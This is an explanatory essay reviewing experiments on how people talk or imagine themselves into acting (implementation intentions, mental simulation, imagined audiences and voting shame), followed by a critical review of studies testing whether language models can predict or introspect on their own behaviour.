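The improvement of two anagrams is an effect on behaviour, but on how well students did the task rather than whether they did it, since every student in the main experiment chose to do the anagrams. The exercise experiment concerned something people often fail to do, but Dolcos and Albarracín recorded only how much exercise the students intended to do. Several of the results are only just statistically significant, and such results often disappear in larger studies. Dolcos and Albarracín cite earlier work for the claim that the grammar of self-talk affects behaviour, but that work, including the "Will I" experiments, is by Albarracín and co-workers, so it isn't independent support.

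Repeating a flattering statement about oneself has even less to do with action. Joanne Wood, Elaine Perunovic and John Lee (2009) asked people to repeat the sentence "I'm a lovable person". People with high self-esteem felt slightly better afterwards, and people with low self-esteem felt worse. The experiment measured feelings, so it gives no reason to think that either group acted differently.

In an experiment by Irving Janis and Bert King (1954), students gave a talk in favour of an assigned view or listened to one. The speakers' opinions generally moved further towards that view than the listeners' did. In a replication of a dissonance experiment across 39 laboratories, Vaidis and colleagues (2024) found that students who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the essay's position, compared with students who wrote about a neutral topic. The replication did not confirm dissonance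 theory's prediction that the shift would be larger for students who felt free to refuse.

Stone, Aronson and colleagues applied the idea to behaviour in an experiment published in 1994. Students recorded a speech urging others to use condoms and then recalled times when they had failed to use them. These students were more likely to buy condoms afterwards than students who had done only one of these things. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to talking oneself into acting, although the students were addressing an audience, and buying condoms on the way out of a laboratory is easier than using them later.

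### From intention to action

Several of these experiments measure only intentions, not behaviour, so it matters how much changing people's intentions changes what they do. Sheeran and Webb (2016) cite a synthesis of 422 studies in which intentions correlated .53 with later behaviour. That is a strong correlation by the standards of psychology, but it can't show what would happen if someone's intention became stronger, because people who intend to exercise, for example, differ from those who don't in many other ways, such as how often they already exercise. Yamaguchi's doubt also applies, because every participant in such a study has stated an intention and may act partly to honour it.

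Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by d = 0.66 and behaviour then changed by d = 0.36, a little over half as much. By that ratio, the advantage of about 0.3 for "you" over "I" in exercise intentions would correspond to less than 0.2 in actual exercise. That is a rough guess, because a technique can affect intention and behaviour differently. In *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour*, McDermott, Oliver and colleagues (2016) ask separately whether the techniques that change one also change the other.

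The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed narrowing the gap between what people intend and what they do with if-then plans, which he calls implementation intentions. "I will take the stairs" states only a goal, while "If I come in through the front door, then I will turn left to the stairs" also specifies when to act. The plan is supposed to link the cue to the act in memory, so that walking through the door brings the stairs to mind before the person starts to consider how tired they are. They then don't have to talk themselves into taking the stairs each morning, or even remember that they made a resolution.

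Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) found an average effect of 0.65 in 94 tests of such plans. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The When and How of Planning*, pooled 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. If half of a group would act without a plan, effects in that range mean that 62% to 77% would act with one. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people strongly wanted to reach the goal. A plan is therefore not much use for talking oneself into something one doesn't want to do. These averages may be too high, because some of the studies were small and one of the reviewers invented the technique.

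A field experiment on turnout compared predicting with planning more directly. Before the 2008 presidential primary in Pennsylvania, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers assigned more than 287,000 people to different telephone scripts or to no call. One script asked people whether they expected to vote. Another also asked when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Asking only for a prediction had no significant effect. Adding the planning questions raised turnout by about 4 percentage points among people the callers reached, and by about 9 points among those who were the only eligible voter in their household. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters may already have made such plans together.

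Among the forms of self-talk in these experiments, the if-then plan has the best evidence of changing whether people act. Its effect is small to medium in the laboratory. It was a few percentage points in this election, where people made the plan because a stranger on the telephone prompted them, rather than on their own.

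## Experiments on imagined outcomes and imagined audiences

Marta could also try to get herself up the stairs without words, by picturing her legs carrying her past the third floor, or a colleague she admires waiting at the top and looking impressed. The colleague's reaction is an imagined social outcome, meaning how a person pictures others reacting to what she is about to do. Sherman suspected that people do what they predict because they have imagined doing it. Other psychologists have since tested imagining directly in dozens of randomised experiments, though few of these seem to have involved an audience.

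### Picturing the act, the steps and the result

Mental simulation means imagining an action or event without physically moving. Cole and colleagues (2021) collected 123 comparisons from randomised experiments, with 5,685 participants, between people who did this and people who didn't. On average, the people who imagined did better by 0.49 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples). An effect of this size would raise a success rate of 50% to about 71%.

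Cole and colleagues sorted the experiments by whether people imagined the act itself (performance simulation), the steps that lead to a goal (process simulation) or the result (outcome simulation). They also recorded whether people imagined things going well, going badly or neither in particular.

| What people pictured | What Marta might picture | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task well | Climbing five floors without a pause | 0.67 |
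| A good result | Feeling fit next summer | 0.23 |
| The steps towards the goal | Packing a lighter bag and turning left at the door | Small, from 5 comparisons |
| Doing badly, or a bad result | Giving up on the second floor | 0.01, from 9 comparisons |

The planned test found no reliable differences between these kinds of simulation. The only evidence that picturing failure helps less than picturing success came from an exploratory analysis that merged the simulations into three groups, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = .047). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of picturing failure runs from −0.41 to 0.44, so picturing failure could be fairly useful or fairly harmful.

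Most of these experiments tested how well people did something, rather than whether they did it. About three fifths of the comparisons concerned motor skills or sport, such as pointing at a target or slalom skiing. Rehearsing a piano exercise mentally may help someone play it more accurately because the rehearsal is a kind of practice. Marta already knows how to climb stairs, so the 26 comparisons on health behaviour are more relevant to her problem than the average across all the comparisons.

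In *Imagery Interventions in Health Behavior*, Conroy and Hagger (2018) pooled 26 studies of health behaviour and related outcomes, about half of them on physical activity. They describe the average effect on behaviour as small. Cole and colleagues cite the same review as finding an effect of about half a standard deviation, similar to their own, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Imagery worked better among older people who weren't students, and when researchers gave detailed instructions. Studies with better methods also found larger effects, which counts against the idea that poor methods produced the results.

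The methods of the studies in the larger review are difficult to judge. Cole and colleagues checked for five safeguards, such as keeping the experimenter unaware of which group a participant was in, and for each one at least two thirds of the studies gave too little information. The average effect was 0.72 when the experimenter knew the participant's group and 0.38 when the experimenter didn't. Only 23 experiments provided this information, so the difference could be due to chance, but an experimenter's expectations would produce a difference like this. About 44% of the experiments gave the comparison group nothing demanding to do, so some of those participants may have guessed that nobody expected them to improve.

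One weakness could instead make the measured effect too small. Only 16% of the comparisons checked whether the comparison group was also imagining the task. A golfer waiting to putt, for example, will probably picture the putt even if she isn't asked to.

Unlike the research on asking people for predictions, this research shows no sign that small studies found larger effects. However, nearly all the studies were small, with an average of about 46 people per comparison, and Cole and colleagues included only published articles. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Q, their measure of spread, was 375, when chance alone would give about 122. Neither the length of the imagining, the number of repetitions, nor the delay before the test accounted for the variation. The median session lasted three minutes and most of the tests took place on the same day, so we can infer little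 from the average about how Marta's daydream on Sunday will affect her on Friday.

Shelley Taylor and her colleagues argued that people should picture the steps towards a goal, which helps them plan, rather than the result, which only makes them want it. In the experiment usually cited for this, Lien Pham and Taylor (1999) had students preparing for an exam imagine studying for it, getting a good grade, or both. The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests because, as Cole and colleagues point out, students who pictured the steps did not score significantly better in the exam than the comparison group. The difference would have been significant at a threshold of 9%, but the usual threshold is 5%. Cole and colleagues counted the effect as zero in their own analysis, as they did with other non-significant results reported without further statistics. This probably understates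 the effect. They also list the average effect from the five comparisons on picturing the steps among the reliable effects in their results, but describe it as not statistically significant in their discussion.

Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist who studies fantasies about the future, has argued that people who enjoy imagining a success may try less hard because they feel as though they have already achieved it. Mental contrasting is meant to prevent this. A person imagines the future she wants and then turns to the present reality, so that she notices what still has to change. Marta would picture being fit next summer, and then standing at the lift doors with a heavy bag.

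*Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* (2019) pools experiments with 1,528 people and finds an average effect of 0.28 on health outcomes up to four weeks later. By the same conversion as before, an effect of that size would raise 50% to about 62%. The average was 0.38 at up to three months, though only five studies followed people for that long. The seven studies that added if-then plans also averaged 0.28, so the plans made no apparent difference. They may still help someone who has done the contrasting, because this comparison is between different studies with different participants.

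The average for mental contrasting is only slightly higher than the 0.23 for picturing a good result alone, and the two literatures overlap, since Cole and colleagues included some mental contrasting experiments in their review. So it isn't clear how much the second step adds.

### Expected feelings and an observer's view

People can also imagine how they will feel afterwards. Noel Brewer, Jessica DeFrank and Melissa Gilkey combined 81 studies of anticipated regret and health behaviour, with 45,618 participants. The more people expected to regret not doing something, the more they intended to do it and the more often they did it. Overall, anticipated regret correlated .50 with intentions and .29 with behaviour.

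These correlations don't show that expecting regret makes anyone act. A woman who has already decided to get vaccinated will naturally say she would regret missing it. Experiments that change the expectation are better evidence. *Interventions to Engage Affective Forecasting in Health-Related Decision Making* (Ellis, Elwyn and colleagues, 2018) pooled 38 such studies and found that changing people's predictions about how a health choice would make them feel led to small but consistent changes in what they did. Asking about regret may not be enough to change behaviour, since the studies of the question-behaviour effect that included such questions found almost no effect.

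Marta could regret taking the lift even if nobody ever knew, whereas shame usually involves the thought of how one looks to somebody else. In *Picture Yourself at the Polls*, Lisa Libby and colleagues (2007) had people imagine an observer's view without specifying who the observer was. On the eve of the 2004 presidential election, they asked registered voters in Ohio to picture themselves voting, either through their own eyes or as an onlooker would see them. Those who took the onlooker's view came to think of themselves as more in favour of voting, and more of them voted.

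Both groups imagined voting, so thinking about voting can't explain the difference between them. But the imagined onlooker was anonymous and had no opinion, and the instructions did not mention approval. Libby and colleagues attribute the result to self-perception: people who picture themselves voting from the outside see themselves as the kind of person who votes, and then act that way. People may also have felt a little proud when they imagined being watched, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The experiment also had no group that pictured nothing, so the onlooker's view might have raised turnout, or the first-person view might have lowered it.

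### Audiences that will really find out

Imagining an audience is different from expecting one. If Marta believes that her colleague will ask on Friday how she got upstairs, she has an ordinary reason to take the stairs, because her choice will affect what she can truthfully say. If she only pictures the colleague watching and knows that nobody will ever ask, her choice can't change anyone's opinion of her, so the picture would have to influence her in some other way. Most of the strong evidence on social approval concerns audiences that people have reason to expect.

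DellaVigna, List and colleagues measured how much an expected question is worth in *Voting to Tell Others* (2016). Friends, relatives and neighbours often ask whether someone voted, and people who didn't vote must then admit it or lie. Let s_V be the value to a person of looking like a voter, s_N the value of looking like a non-voter, L the unpleasantness of lying and N the number of times she expects people to ask. The extra reason to vote is then

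N × [max(s_V, s_N − L) − max(s_N, s_V − L)].

The first term in the brackets is the best a voter can do when somebody asks, and the second is the best a non-voter can do. Suppose that looking like a voter is worth $4 more to Marta than looking like a non-voter, and that a lie costs her $7. If she doesn't vote, she will admit it, so voting gains her $4 each time someone asks. If looking like a voter were worth $12 more to her, she would lie if she hadn't voted, so voting would gain her only the $7 cost of the lie. The gain per question can't exceed the cost of lying, however much she cares about her image.

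To estimate these values, the researchers visited households near Chicago in 2011. They chose households in which, according to official records, either every registered voter or none had voted in the previous year's congressional election. The day before the visit, some households received a flyer announcing a survey, and others received one that also said the survey would be about whether they had voted. Non-voting households were 20% less likely to take part if the flyer mentioned the subject. Cutting the promised payment from $10 to nothing had a similar effect. Voting households were no more likely to take part when the flyer mentioned the subject, and if anything slightly less likely.

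The researchers also offered some people either $5 or a survey cut from ten minutes to two if they said they hadn't voted. Without a reward, about half of non-voters lie and say they voted. The reward reduced that share by 12 percentage points, while the share of voters who falsely said they hadn't voted rose by only 2 points, which could have been chance. Voters evidently disliked looking like non-voters enough to turn down the money or the shorter survey.

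DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that people value looking like a voter at $7 more than looking like a non-voter, and value avoiding a lie to a surveyor at about $7. Survey respondents said that people had asked them about the election five times on average. The total value of voting to tell others is about $15 a person rather than $35, because some people care little about their image and those who care a great deal can still lie. This motive adds about 2 percentage points to turnout, from a base of 60%.

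The motive was shame at admitting that one hadn't voted. Even people who had voted preferred, on average, not to be asked. This may be specific to that election, since it went badly for Democrats and the suburbs were mostly Democratic. Voters who had registered for the Republican primaries seemed to welcome the survey. Non-voters might also avoid such surveys because politics bores them, but that wouldn't explain why so many of them lied or why the rewards affected them more.

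If expecting to be asked whether they voted motivates people to vote, telling them that one more person will ask should raise turnout. DellaVigna and colleagues tested this a few days before two elections with flyers announcing that researchers would visit and ask people whether they had voted. A comparison group got a flyer that only reminded them of the election, so a reminder can't explain the difference between the groups. The table shows the results alongside those of two other experiments they describe.

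| What people learned before the election | What the audience would know | Difference in turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers will visit and ask (2010) | Whatever the person says | +1.3 points |
| Researchers will visit and ask (2012) | Whatever the person says | +0.1 points |
| Someone may call and ask (Rogers, Ternovski and Yoeli) | Whatever the person says | +0.2 points |
| A letter shows their own and their neighbours' voting records (Gerber, Green and Larimer) | The official record | +8 points |

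Neither flyer result is statistically significant by the usual standard, though both are compatible with the model's predicted effect of 0.3 points. The letter had a far larger effect. Its recipients could not lie about whether they had voted, and the people who would find out were their neighbours instead of a passing surveyor. Some of the difference may come from the elections, as the letter went out before a primary with little competition, where campaigns can change turnout more easily.

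Making behaviour public works outside elections too. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) found that public recognition led people to do more in all of its experiments on gym attendance and charitable work. High performers benefited substantially from the recognition and low performers suffered from it, so pride does matter to some people in some settings. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, checked the arithmetic for the charitable-work experiments, but not for the gym, and obtained the same figures.

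These results are poor evidence for the power of imagination, because the people involved only needed to believe that somebody would ask or find out, not to picture anything vividly.

### The approval-reward hypothesis

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies what motivations a brain-like AI might need, has proposed that imagining an audience is rewarding in itself. In his account, the human brain has an innate drive, which he calls approval reward, that makes a person feel pleasure when someone she likes or admires seems to feel good about her, and displeasure when that person seems to feel bad about her. The reward is stronger when she feels friendlier towards the person and when the person seems more important to her.

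Thinking about approval can trigger the same signal. Byrnes expects an imagined reaction to produce a much weaker signal than a real one, but people can imagine a reaction at any moment, and it takes no effort. He therefore suspects that thousands of times a day, often without noticing, people think about how they would look to others. He thinks this is often what we call pride. If Marta's friends admire people who take the stairs, she might feel a small reward with each flight just from briefly imagining them seeing her.

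Byrnes also uses the idea to explain why people see some of their wishes as truly their own and others as temptations. Thinking about oneself usually involves some thought of how one looks to others, so wishes that others admire feel better on reflection. For example, someone who lives among people who prize the outdoors will blame laziness when she stays in bed with a novel. If they prized reading instead, she would blame restlessness when she went out for a walk.

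This is a conjecture. Byrnes places the drive in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified some of the cells his theory needs. His evidence is mostly everyday observations, including some about himself. When somebody important to him praises one of his posts, he wants to reread it, and he has come to think that he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph as he reads. He may be right, but Nisbett and Wilson found people constructing this kind of explanation of their own behaviour from plausible theories.

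The hypothesis's most distinctive prediction is that people will be slightly reluctant to break a norm even when they are certain that nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box that contains a giant spider and feeling anxious at first, despite knowing that it can't get out. The imagined audience should also matter more if it consists of people one admires. For example, a thirteen-year-old should care more about impressing an imagined seventeen-year-old than an imagined teacher. The effect should be weak in people whose bodies react little to others. Byrnes uses this to explain why sociopaths will readily try to win pity when most people would find it embarrassing.

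Some of the findings on voting fit Byrnes's account. He expects people to avoid those who would disapprove of them, and the non-voters near Chicago avoided the survey. He also expects people to think of social approval when they picture themselves as an onlooker would. But people who only wanted a good reputation would also avoid the survey, and Libby's self-perception account explains the effect of the onlooker's view without appealing to reward.

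One reader of Byrnes's post objected that approval reward can't explain how people came to punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar wins approval from honest people only if they take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and they will do so only if they have already seen people punish what they dislike. Byrnes's reply relies on another motive to get punishment started. In this account, people first become angry for reasons unrelated to approval, as when one sister wants pizza and the other keeps pressing for sushi. Once everyone has learned that people get angry at acts they dislike, showing anger becomes a way to display one's values. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know more about how people come to see each other as friends or enemies.

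Another reader described being very sensitive to other people's opinions but feeling almost no guilt, even after seriously hurting someone close. According to Byrnes's theory, a strong drive for approval should make such acts feel bad. He suggested that the reader might feel guilt without noticing it, because the reader also had trouble identifying emotions. The reader doubted that this was the whole explanation. One case can't refute the theory, but the theory also allows many exceptions. Byrnes says disapproval would have no effect if, for example, a person isn't paying attention, regards the other as an enemy or thinks them unimportant. He also counts rebels as conforming to the norms of some other group. Each of these claims is reasonable, but together they could fit almost any result unless a researcher first measured whom the participants admired.

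Testing the main prediction would require an act that stays private. Researchers could ask people to picture either an admired friend or a stranger learning of their choice, while guaranteeing that neither would. If picturing the friend affected people's choices no more than picturing the stranger, the result would count against the hypothesis.

### Picturing approval or arguing with oneself

No published experiment seems to have tested whether someone like Marta should imagine her impressed colleague or tell herself why she ought to climb. Fritz Renner and colleagues (2019) came closer than most by comparing people who imagined doing activities they had planned with people who received reminders of them. But their study didn't test imagining an audience or giving oneself reasons to act. Some of the comparison groups in Cole and colleagues' review did verbal tasks, but those were meant to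 keep people busy, not to persuade them.

Comparing average effects may not be a reliable way to rank these techniques. Cole and colleagues compare their average of 0.49 with the much smaller 0.17 that another review found for rewarding oneself, and conclude that mental simulation may be particularly potent. The same reasoning would rank imagery above self-talk, where addressing oneself as "you" instead of "I" had an effect of about 0.3.

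The numbers don't measure the same thing. The self-talk figure compares two ways of talking to oneself, and it concerns intentions to exercise. The imagery figure compares imagining with not imagining, and it mostly concerns how well people performed. Very few of the comparisons behind it can have involved a pictured reaction from other people, and Cole and colleagues have no category for such reactions. (Seven comparisons dealt with social behaviour such as cooperation, but that describes what people did afterwards, not whom they imagined.)

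Even if every study had measured stair climbing, the averages could mislead, because each effect is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation across individuals. Suppose that imagining the colleague and arguing with oneself both add two climbs a week. That is an effect of 0.5 in an office where weekly climbs have a standard deviation of 4, but only 0.2 in an office where a few enthusiasts raise the standard deviation to 10. If researchers had tested imagery in the first office and self-talk in the second, imagery would appear more than twice as effective.

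A direct test would also have to separate the form of a thought from its content. Imagining an impressed colleague is both pictorial and social, while "the stairs are good for my heart" is verbal and about health. If the first worked better, either the picture or the approval could be responsible. The test would therefore need two more thoughts, such as Marta telling herself "Anna would be impressed" and Marta picturing a healthier heart. Randomly assigning people to the four thoughts would show whether pictures work better than words and whether approval works better than health. The researchers would have to count actual climbs and make clear that the colleague will never hear about them, since otherwise they would be studying an expected audience again.

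Such an experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 50% of one group took the stairs and 55% of another did. Four groups of that size would contain more people than all 123 comparisons in Cole and colleagues' review combined.

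## Tests of language models on single answers

Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, but a language model can answer thousands of questions in one experiment. This makes it practical to run the standard test of privileged access, which requires training an outsider model on the first model's behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Looking Inward*, and much of the later research responds to their results.

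### Training a model to predict itself

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts. For example, they told a model to suppose it had to complete a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of its reply. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether its reply would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. They asked about a feature rather than the whole reply because a model could reproduce the whole reply by ignoring the word "suppose" and completing the sentence. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

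Models did badly at this without special training. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. The other models did no better than that baseline.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, and tested them on six sets of tasks that were not in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%. To find out whether the examples alone explained this rise, they trained a second model on the same number of examples about GPT-4o.

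| Model whose answers are the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point over the other models that predicted it.

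The trained models also got better at predicting how often their answers would have a given feature, although their training examples gave only the most likely answer and no percentages. For example, if a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter is "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own answers reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training a model on another model's answers reduced it only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other features of its replies.

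A model might predict its behaviour by repeating stored facts about itself rather than drawing on its current state. To check this, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been repeating stored facts about its old behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often. However, the predictions matched neither behaviour in about 43% of cases, and the experiment had no second model for comparison, so Binder and colleagues call it indirect evidence.

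Even the trained models did poorly on harder predictions. GPT-4o did no better than the baseline at predicting the third word of its reply, and models had trouble naming the main character of a story they would write. The training didn't consistently improve their results on broader tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks where copies of a model had to coordinate.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model answers by working out its next word internally. This would explain why "u" is easier to predict than the name of a character, who might not appear until the story's second sentence. The experiments therefore support a narrow kind of privileged access. After training, some models can predict simple features of the start of a reply better than an outsider can, though they are still wrong about half the time.

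### Asking without training

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, which researchers can download and examine, without training them to predict themselves. They used the fact that a language model assigns a probability to any sentence. Given two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", they measured the model's preference as

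log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P(S₁) and P(S₂) are the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and recorded how strongly it favoured one answer. If it consulted its own probabilities when answering, its answers should fit those probabilities better than they fit another model's.

A model's answers may fit its own probabilities better than they fit a very different model's, even if it has no access to them, because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Song and colleagues therefore included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They also measured how closely each pair of models agreed in their probabilities and accounted for that similarity in the analysis.

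Most models judged the sentences well by either method, but the methods often disagreed about individual pairs. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25. After allowing for similarity, Song and colleagues found no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities. They found the same in a simpler task, where models chose the better next word in passages from Wikipedia, news articles, nonsense sentences and strings of random words. The largest models did not show an advantage either.

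The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training, and Song and colleagues never trained their models. The questions differed too. A model that can work out its next word could answer "what would your second character be?", but that ability wouldn't be enough for it to work out how much probability it assigns to each of two sentences that someone else wrote.

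The two groups also compared self-prediction with predictions by different kinds of outside model. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, and 30,000 examples may not be enough for one to learn how the other behaves. Two versions of a model that differ only in their random starting numbers already behave the same way in most cases. If each predicted the other's answer by working out its own, it would usually be right. Song and colleagues could then find little difference between a model's predictions of itself and of a nearly identical model, even if both models had access to their own behaviour.

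The arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose a model's stated preferences are a noisy reading of its own probabilities and correlate with them at c. If another model's probabilities correlate with the first model's at s, and the noise is unrelated to either, the first model's statements will correlate with the second model's probabilities at

c × s.

If c is 0.20 and s is 0.90, the result is 0.18. It rises steadily to 0.20 as the models become more alike, and doesn't jump when they are the same model. Song and colleagues were looking for such a jump, so its absence doesn't rule out weak self-access. But shared knowledge of English explains their data more easily, because models from other families fitted slightly better than their similarity would predict. Even if the models have weak self-access, a correlation below 0.25 would make their reports a poor guide to their probabilities.

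Training doesn't always give a model an advantage in predicting its own answers either. Zeng and colleagues found that after Qwen and Llama models underwent reinforcement learning on questions about their own behaviour, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's answers better than the Llama model itself could.

### Predicting the next word, a later choice or an earlier prompt

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) classifies these abilities by what the model has to work out. The π stands for a model's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible next word after any text. Policy introspection means working out something about this rule, such as the second word of a reply, without writing the reply first. Mechanistic introspection also involves the model's internal workings, such as which of its circuits are active. Naphade and colleagues tested only policy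 introspection, which they divide into three types.

| Type | What the model has to work out | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | A feature of the next few words | Predict a particular word of its reply |
| Long-term | A feature that emerges over a long reply | Predict which side of an ethical dilemma it will favour after reasoning |
| Inverse | The input that led to a given output | Identify which prompt produced one of its replies |

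Binder and colleagues' question about the second character is short-term, while their question about a story's main character is closer to long-term. The distinction is useful because a model that does well on one type may not do well on another. In Naphade and colleagues' tests, for example, Llama 3.3 70B did best at predicting particular words and later choices, but Grok 4.1 Fast was much better at identifying prompts.

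Naphade and colleagues also report that models without extra training predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This seems to conflict with the earlier findings on untrained models, but the evidence is weaker than in either of those studies. This is because the other models had not been trained on the behaviour of the models they were predicting, and the analysis did not control for similarity between models.

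The main text and appendix also describe the prompt-identification test differently, with five candidate prompts in the main text and three in the appendix. Guessing would therefore be right either 20% or 33% of the time. Nine of the ten models scored between 36% and 47%, which is well above chance with five candidates but could be close to it with three.

For each ethical dilemma, researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the probability that it would choose each option. They asked for an immediate answer, an answer after step-by-step reasoning, and a prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning. The prediction was closer than the immediate answer to the reasoned one, so the model wasn't just repeating its immediate answer. But asking for a prediction may have made its probabilities more cautious, which could have brought them closer to the reasoned ones. Asking what AI models in general would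 conclude after reasoning might have had the same effect.

### Nine kinds of question about one prompt

The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues covers a wider range of predictions about a model's behaviour, using maths problems, programming exercises, potentially harmful requests and questions that test for social stereotypes. For each prompt, researchers ask the model about its behaviour and compare its answer with what it does.

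| Question to the model | What the researchers check |
|---|---|
| Will this edit to the prompt change your answer? | Whether the most common answer changes |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | How often the answer changes |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | Which edit changes it most often |
| Which part of the prompt matters most? | Which part changes the answer most often when removed |
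| Can you write an edit that would change your answer? | Whether the proposed edit works |
| What will you write? | How similar the prediction is to the actual reply |
| How likely is your reply to have a certain feature? | How often the feature appears |
| How likely are you to be right? | How often the answer is correct |
| How confident were you in your answer? | The confidence it reported when answering |

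Skill is a model's raw score minus the score of a dummy predictor, which ignores the individual prompt. If 80% of edits leave a model's answer unchanged, always predicting "no change" scores 0.80, so a model that predicts correctly 85% of the time has a skill of 0.05.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest skill of the 18 ranked models, at 0.147, where 0 is no better than the dummy and 1 is the maximum. The table compares it with the other six open models.

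| Open model | Average skill |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.107 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.077 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 |

Larger or more capable models don't always rank higher. Qwen3-8B has about a ninth as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as Llama-3.3-70B, but scored higher. When models had to predict whether an edit would change their answer, some smaller and mid-range models also showed more skill than several of the strongest ones.

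These averages probably overstate how well the models predict their own behavior on individual prompts. On two tasks, predicting the full reply and writing a successful edit, the dummy predictor scores zero, so everything a model gets right counts as skill. A model that scored 0.4 on both tasks and showed no skill on the other seven would average 0.089, which is higher than the averages of four of the seven models in the table. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that these two tasks contribute much of the total.

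The ranking also used only one reply per prompt, so when a question asked how often something would happen, the measured rate was either 0 or 1. Zeng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with more samples and found that this made little difference. Rewording the questions also made little difference to the raw scores of six leading models, so the specific wording probably doesn't explain the weak results.

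Individual failures suggest what the models may be doing instead of predicting themselves. In one maths problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that the dataset listed Alex's weight as 497 pounds, one pound less than the problem implies, and ran the edited problem ten times on each of three models. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in nine runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten and Claude Opus 4.7 in three.

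When asked separately whether the note would change their answer, all three models answered no. They gave almost the same explanation, that the note was inconsistent with the problem, so they would rely on the stated relationship between the weights. A careful pupil should treat the note this way, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually did not. Claude's prediction counted as correct because its most common answer didn't change. The prediction may have been right because Claude usually behaves like a careful pupil, not because it used any information about itself.

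Claude made a similar mistake in the programming exercise where it put its chance of using a listed function at 0.92 and the measured rate was 0.20. It reasoned that programmers would normally use the function max(), but four of its five programs used an ordinary comparison. (Five programs are enough to show the error. If the true rate were 0.92, one or none of five would contain such a function only about twice in 10,000 tries.)

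Another item asked Claude how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take and told it to give a smaller number than it calculated. Claude predicted that removing this instruction would change its answer most. But it had ignored the instruction in all five runs, and removing the request for an answer in hours changed the answer every time.

In all these examples, the forecast matches what the prompt asks for or what a competent person would do. Zeng and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such errors are. The low skill scores are stronger evidence that models' predictions of how they will respond to a particular prompt are generally little better than guesses based on their overall habits.

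### Choices instead of statements

A model might use information about itself when making a choice even if it can't report that information accurately. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with two games based on experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure. Ackerman distrusts models' statements about themselves because training rewards models for producing plausible and pleasing text.

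In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The goal is to get as many correct answers as possible as a team, and the prompt includes the teammate's record on similar questions. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions without a teammate. If a model can predict which questions it is likely to get wrong, it should pass those on more often.

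A model could also just pass on questions that look difficult, such as long ones or ones on specialist subjects. Ackerman therefore controlled for such features when calculating the correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation was never above 0.3, and few models showed a reliable effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

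Correctness is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. For some models, Ackerman could instead measure entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers. Entropy predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. A model can't access these probabilities while choosing whether to delegate, but an earlier stage of its processing may contain a related signal.

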